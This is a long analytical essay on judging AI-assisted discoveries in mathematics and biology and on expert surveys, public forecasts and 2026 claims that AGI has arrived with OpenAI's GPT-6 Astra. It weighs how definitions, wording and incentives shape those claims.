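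An explanation may also come later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately. Tao (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* how mathematicians normally absorb a result. They check it, write it up clearly, publish it and finally work it into the standard theory, replacing the first proof with the "right proof". But a short proof may not exist. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Decades later, others had shortened the list of cases but still needed a computer.

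AI might also write the explanations. Tao finds that current models spell and format almost perfectly but often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. Making the text smoother could even do harm, because it may remove the apologies and unusually careful lemmas that show readers of human papers which parts were difficult.

A model might also understand a proof that nobody else can follow. A person who understands why a method works can usually tell where else it will work, so successful reuse is one sign of understanding. There is some evidence of such reuse in AI-produced mathematics. Alpöge and Claude extended their argument to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar problems, and four other papers in OpenAI's release build on its weaker result about primes. Reuse doesn't prove understanding, though, because an engineer can apply a formula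 to a new bridge without knowing why the formula is true.

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians have always been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two jobs, with AI finding new objects and people working out what they are. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects practical benefits to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas in the 372 sets of results. He says people could leave the understanding to AI too, though he would rather they didn't.

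### Choosing the problem

In every case so far, a person had posed the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traces AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions left by Erdős. Some of these questions needed more human work before a machine could attempt them. Quanta reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly.

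Tao's account of how mathematicians absorb a proof starts with an existing problem. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) objects that this account leaves out where mathematical claims come from. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still rates people as better than machines at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

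Models choose some questions themselves. To prove a hard theorem, a mathematician has to decide which smaller statements would help, and Claude evidently did a lot of this in the Riemann proof. Those statements can be judged by whether they helped prove the theorem, but there is no comparable test for questions in a new field of research. After Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians needed decades to find out how much depended on it.

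Deutsch's argument is strongest on this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Developers can test whether a proof is valid, but they can't yet test whether a question will be worth asking. ARC-AGI-4 will have a similar problem if it rewards invention. Researchers could mix questions from models with questions from mathematicians, hide who wrote each, and see which ones experts choose to work on. A popular question might still lead nowhere, so the researchers would have to follow the results for years.

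### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the system does, so the agents had at most found it without explaining it. Experiments would have to establish its function.

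Even the finding is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

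Two groups that search the same databases for systems like CRISPR may also find the same one independently, as often happens in a busy field. An independent rediscovery would be as good evidence of Claude's ability as a first discovery, although the Copenhagen team would deserve credit for finding it first. A search that experts had steered toward the right family of enzymes would be much weaker evidence. The enzyme looks the same in either case, which is Deutsch's point about behaviour, so outsiders would need the agents' instructions and a log of the search to tell which had happened.

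### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Empirical science has an older example of the difference between a correct answer and an explanation. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. The law also explains tides and falling apples.

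In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that can predict orbits, as Kepler did, has also found the law of gravity that explains them, as Newton did. They trained a model on simulated orbits until its predictions were very accurate, then gave it a small amount of data about the forces on the planets and examined how it filled in the rest. A model that had found Newton's law would need only a few examples, because the law determines the other forces from the masses and distances. This model did badly, and when the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical law.

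The model could still predict orbits because a planet's recent positions are enough to continue the curve. Across the experiments, models that did better on this kind of test also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

In a later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a similar model differently and let it see only the most recent positions. This model did develop an internal representation of the forces, so this type of network can find something like Newton's law. But the researchers already knew that only the recent past matters in Newtonian physics, and they built that knowledge into the experiment.

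The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Vafa and colleagues, because they come from a different kind of system. The orbit model only predicted positions. Systems like Claude can write down a hypothesis, look for flaws in it and try another, which is much closer to the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch describes. However, they were trained on a great deal of physics, so if one of them states Newton's law correctly, that isn't evidence that it discovered the law. To get around this, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

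### How often, and how independently

Epoch AI calls results like the one on unit distances an "existence proof". One clear case is enough to show that AI can make a major contribution to research, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, the computing cost or how much human help they had. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Willison noted that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

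Three collections of problems do have a known total:

| Problems | Attempted | Solved or advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | about 9% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, as of August 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% |

First Proof is the best controlled of these. Mathematicians contributed problems they had already solved but had never posted online, so no model could have read the answers. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the results. The 70 per cent overstates the performance of any single system, because a problem counted if at least one of four systems got a passing grade. The other two rates are for problems that nobody had solved. If only full solutions count, OpenAI's rate falls to about 6 per cent. The FrontierMath figure comes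 from a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI. The commenter added that the three solved problems were among the less interesting ones.

Each of these rates depends on which problems people picked, so none is AI's general rate of discovery. A low rate can still be impressive. A mathematician who solved 6 per cent of 4,000 open problems would have solved about 240, far more than anyone manages in a career.

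It is harder to measure how independently the AI worked. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. People prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results with the model, according to the OpenAI statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians had contributed to OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

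Alpöge's candid account is better than a bare announcement, but it is one person's memory of a collaboration and can't show whether Claude would have succeeded without him. Researchers could find out by giving fresh copies of the same model the same problem, some with a mathematician's early ideas and some without, and publishing every attempt. They would have to make sure none of the copies had been exposed to the finished proof.

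## Expert surveys, forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

Tests of AI often disagree, so people also ask experts how close AGI is. Experts can weigh evidence that no benchmark captures, but they have had only failed predictions of AGI to learn from. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

### What researchers want

A report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for the field, included a survey of 475 people. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that about two thirds were academics and a fifth worked in companies. When they had to choose a priority, 77 per cent picked designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent picked the direct pursuit of AGI.

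That is only weak evidence that researchers reject AGI as a goal, because someone who wants AGI built safely could also choose the first answer. zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research and 82 per cent favoured public ownership of AGI. Most respondents therefore seem to accept AGI as one aim among several.

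Researchers appear more cautious in a newer survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed, but the two results are compatible, since people can want to slow development without halting it.

In the most quoted AAAI result, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using more computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The report also drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that the systems of the time planned badly over long periods, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.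 Planning has improved a great deal since then, but poor memory still caused problems for the AI agent that managed a Stockholm café in 2026.

Nobody can easily check whether the 76 per cent were right, because the answer depends on what counts as a current approach. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and they give models tools and saved notes. If such a system became AGI, some respondents would admit they had been wrong, while others would say the question was about a different approach.

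Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and AAAI warns that this may bias the results. People who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger views on AGI than their colleagues.

### How the wording moves the date

A larger survey defined its target much more exactly but still produced dates decades apart. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked another group the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116.

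Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a machine performing surgery probably makes people more cautious than thinking only about "tasks".

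Another difference in wording had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 per cent, and their answers pointed to 2040, 17 years away. Others estimated the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance by 2057, 34 years away.

Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, and the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, while the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The date for all tasks had moved by only one year in the previous six. Neither date is reliable, but researchers clearly came to expect faster progress. Both questions also set a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, since AI would not meet it if people still did even one task better or more cheaply.

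### What public forecasts count as AGI

Public forecasts have the same problem, because each has its own rule for deciding when AGI has arrived. On Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter a prediction, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, do well on a broad knowledge exam, solve a set of programming problems and assemble a model car from its instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the nearly 2,000 responses on Metaculus averaged a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033.

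The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares both with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

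| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system passes all four tests | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
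| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |

The Metaculus tests could wrongly exclude a system that did every office job in the world but couldn't build the model car. They could also wrongly count a system as AGI if it passed all four tests but couldn't run a shop.

The 2050 date depends on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and AGI becomes more likely than not only some years later. The limit on cost also makes this definition stricter. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's score was nearly perfect, but it cost well over five times as much per game as the human testers, so it would have failed a limit like this.

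Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's date had been late 2029. He changed it partly because measurements showed faster progress and partly because he lowered his standard. He had assumed an automated coder would need to succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, the lower standard alone brings the date forward by about six months. He may well be right to lower it, but a reader who saw only the two dates would attribute the whole change to faster progress.

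Benaich grades his own predictions each year. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee points out that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" without a definition. At the end of 2027, Benaich's supporters could point to a company that had declared AGI while his critics pointed to a job that AI still did badly.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

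In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. They distinguish between when a system first has a given ability, when such systems are widely used, and when they measurably affect society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

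The review also confuses two definitions. It says the 2023 survey's question about all tasks asked when machines could do most professions as well as a typical person, but that wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The 2023 question required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A reader who relied on the review's description would think that researchers expected typical human performance in 2047, when they had given that date for something far harder. Language models drafted most of the review, and Sarma and colleagues checked and revised it.

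People with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data reach very different conclusions about AGI. According to the review, the central dispute is whether more computing and data, with gradual improvements to current methods, will be enough to achieve it. Some researchers expect steady progress to lead to AGI, while others, such as Yann LeCun, think a new design is necessary. A shared definition of AGI would make this disagreement clearer but would not settle it.

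### How good the forecasts have been

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but some forecasts about smaller steps can already be checked. In 2025, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave it about 81 per cent or more and another quarter 30 per cent or less. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. Whether that counts as AI solving it depends on how much human help the question allows. If it does count, it came about fourteen years before the deadline, which is some evidence that the lower estimates were too low, though events with a 30 per cent chance do sometimes happen. The researchers in the 2023 survey had also expected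 AI to need more than ten years to solve such a problem.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they predicted would happen within six months took six to eighteen. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue.

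These results are a good reason to trust superforecasters less on AI than on elections or wars. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because AI improves much faster on some kinds of task than on others. A forecaster could underestimate AI progress in mathematics and still overestimate it in managing a café.

Critics often complain that experts always put AGI 15 to 25 years away. An older analysis of a limited set of predictions found this pattern, and Sarma and colleagues list it as a possible bias. Metaculus forecasts, at least, have departed from this pattern, with the median falling from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven by early 2026.

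### Changes of mind in late 2026

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This is a far higher standard than matching a well-educated adult or a typical worker. Others also revised their views that month, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

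Patel's main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, so his forecast depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Some AI research does resemble it, because a researcher can change a program, run it and see whether the score improves. Other parts need judgement about what is worth measuring. When models designed new AI tests for METR in 2026, its staff considered none of them useful.

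Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He and Patel disagree less than the gap between 2030 and 2040 suggests, because AI could match every expert years before companies had the robots and factories to automate all work.

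The target of a forecast can also shift within a single publication. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks the changing forecasts of Erdil and other well-known researchers. Its title refers to all cognitive labour, but its chart caption refers to most of it. The difference matters because automating the last few per cent could take many years.

François Chollet's standard for AGI concerns learning rather than labour. He was an early reviewer of ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra. The post calls the model a "noticeable step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI. Someone who shares Chollet's standard could therefore be very impressed by Astra without accepting that AGI has arrived, while someone who cares only about paid work might not find the games impressive at all.

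### The first claims that AGI had arrived

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was primitive by later standards.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes their argument and Agüera y Arcas's more recent defence of it. In this argument, generality and level of ability are separate, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but not very good, like an early language model. Developers trained the language models only to predict the next word, yet the models could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters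 it can go on to an open-ended range of other tasks.

One objection is that language and reasoning are partly separate in the human brain, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that they are not separate in language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better than people from less reading. His standard is demanding, but it raises the same issue of efficiency as Chollet's definition.

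Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right to separate how general a system is from how well it performs. But their conclusion that AGI has already arrived follows only if AGI means breadth at any level of ability. Most definitions also require human-level performance. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, could attempt almost any text task but did many of them badly, and it scored only 27 per cent on the Hendrycks battery of mental abilities.

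In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that current models already had human-level general intelligence. They said that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking, since no person would meet the first two conditions. They also cited a study in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Turing had predicted a rate of at least 30 per cent.

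Chen and colleagues argue well against standards that no human could meet, but their positive argument is weaker. We accept that a stranger has general intelligence after a short conversation because people who talk well usually have many other abilities. Deep Blue showed that such inferences can fail for machines. A model that talks like a person for five minutes might lose track of a project after a week, which very few people who can hold a normal conversation would do.

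The philosopher Edward Feser replied to Chen and colleagues in an essay called *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. According to the blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, he objected that they defined intelligence too loosely. If he means that good answers are not the same as real understanding, his objection resembles Searle's Chinese room argument, which is about whether a machine has a mind, not what work it can do.

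### OpenAI's "AGI era"

When OpenAI presented Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people might later see the model as the moment AGI was created (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). In another interview he said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was now more about the company's mission and spirit.

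These statements are hard to test. "Not unreasonable to feel" describes what people may sensibly believe, and Brockman did not say what would prove him wrong. Sam Altman, who runs the same company, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated much more directly in a post that "AGI has arrived", also without a definition.

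Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He was probably right, but such failures would refute only a claim that Astra matches every human ability. Google DeepMind's definition covers most cognitive tasks, so a system could fail at a few tasks that a child can do and still qualify as AGI.

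Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that without a stable definition or way of measuring AGI, nobody could judge that Astra had achieved it. By the same reasoning, nobody could judge that Astra had failed to achieve it. Huxiu argued that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because a real breakthrough would end the argument. But people who define AGI differently could still disagree after a real breakthrough, just as two people who mean different things by "tall" can disagree about someone whose exact height they know.

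### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research organisation devoted to the subject, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It separated results for Astra itself from results for OpenAI's other models:

| Evidence | Which system it came from |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | Astra, tested by ARC Prize |
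| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems (97.6%) | Astra, reported by OpenAI |
| Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models |
| The Lovelace Test of originality | Earlier GPT models |
| A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations | A stronger internal model, after which Astra helped to formalise and verify the proof |

Astra did extremely well on the first two. Evidence from earlier models is indirect but fairly persuasive for the imitation game, because a newer model usually keeps its predecessor's conversational skills. Inferring an older model's abilities from a newer one's is much less reliable. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable system, so it shows what OpenAI can build but not what Astra could have discovered.

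Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed parts of general intelligence. Several tests on the Society's list need far more than a language model and a few days. The coffee test needs a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree as people do, which would take much longer than the week between Astra's release and the Society's comparison. Brockman and Huang therefore could not have relied on these tests when they made their claims, though the missing results are not evidence that Astra would fail.

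### Who is making the claim

Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that such models run on. Sarma and colleagues describe a circular pattern in which the companies that invest most in AI also make the boldest forecasts. Their forecasts help justify the investment, and observers then treat the investment as evidence for the forecasts. A company may also invest because it fears a competitor will reach AGI first, even if it doubts that AGI is close.

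Experts with a stake in the answer can still be right. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were more accurate than the superforecasters, perhaps because they had seen models that outsiders had not. But inside knowledge helps more with predicting what the next model will do than with deciding whether to call it AGI. Outsiders can check such predictions within months, whereas a claim to have reached AGI depends on a definition, and a company can choose one that suits it.

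Critics also have a stake in how AI models are judged. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models, such as the rules GPT-6 Astra wrote down for the games it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and found its use of these rules "extraordinarily" vindicating. He also complained that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics. If so, the first expert opinions on Astra came from an unusually favourable group.

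### A test agreed in advance

Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to his own test. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who expected faster progress, had bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI succeeding at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

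Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game. Others need professional skill, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases or writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Another is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to write a Pulitzer-quality book, write an Oscar-quality screenplay and make a Nobel-quality discovery, all with little or no human help.

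Forrester, which thinks that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It points out that he helped write the Hendrycks definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The second point is largely fair. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system that completes eight must do at least one of those three, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. But Marcus did not invent the test in response to Astra, or to escape the Hendrycks definition, which came out about ten months after the bet.

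Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that it could do well at the video game and at converting proofs. They are not enough to predict how it would do on the other tasks. Judges will also have a lot of discretion on the three hardest tasks, because the criteria use the word "quality".

The test is still better evidence than most expert opinion, although its standard is too high for ordinary definitions of AGI. Two people who disagreed about the future of AI chose the tasks, pass mark and deadline together before either knew the result. A survey could do the same by asking each expert which result would change their mind, then asking them the survey question again once the result is known.
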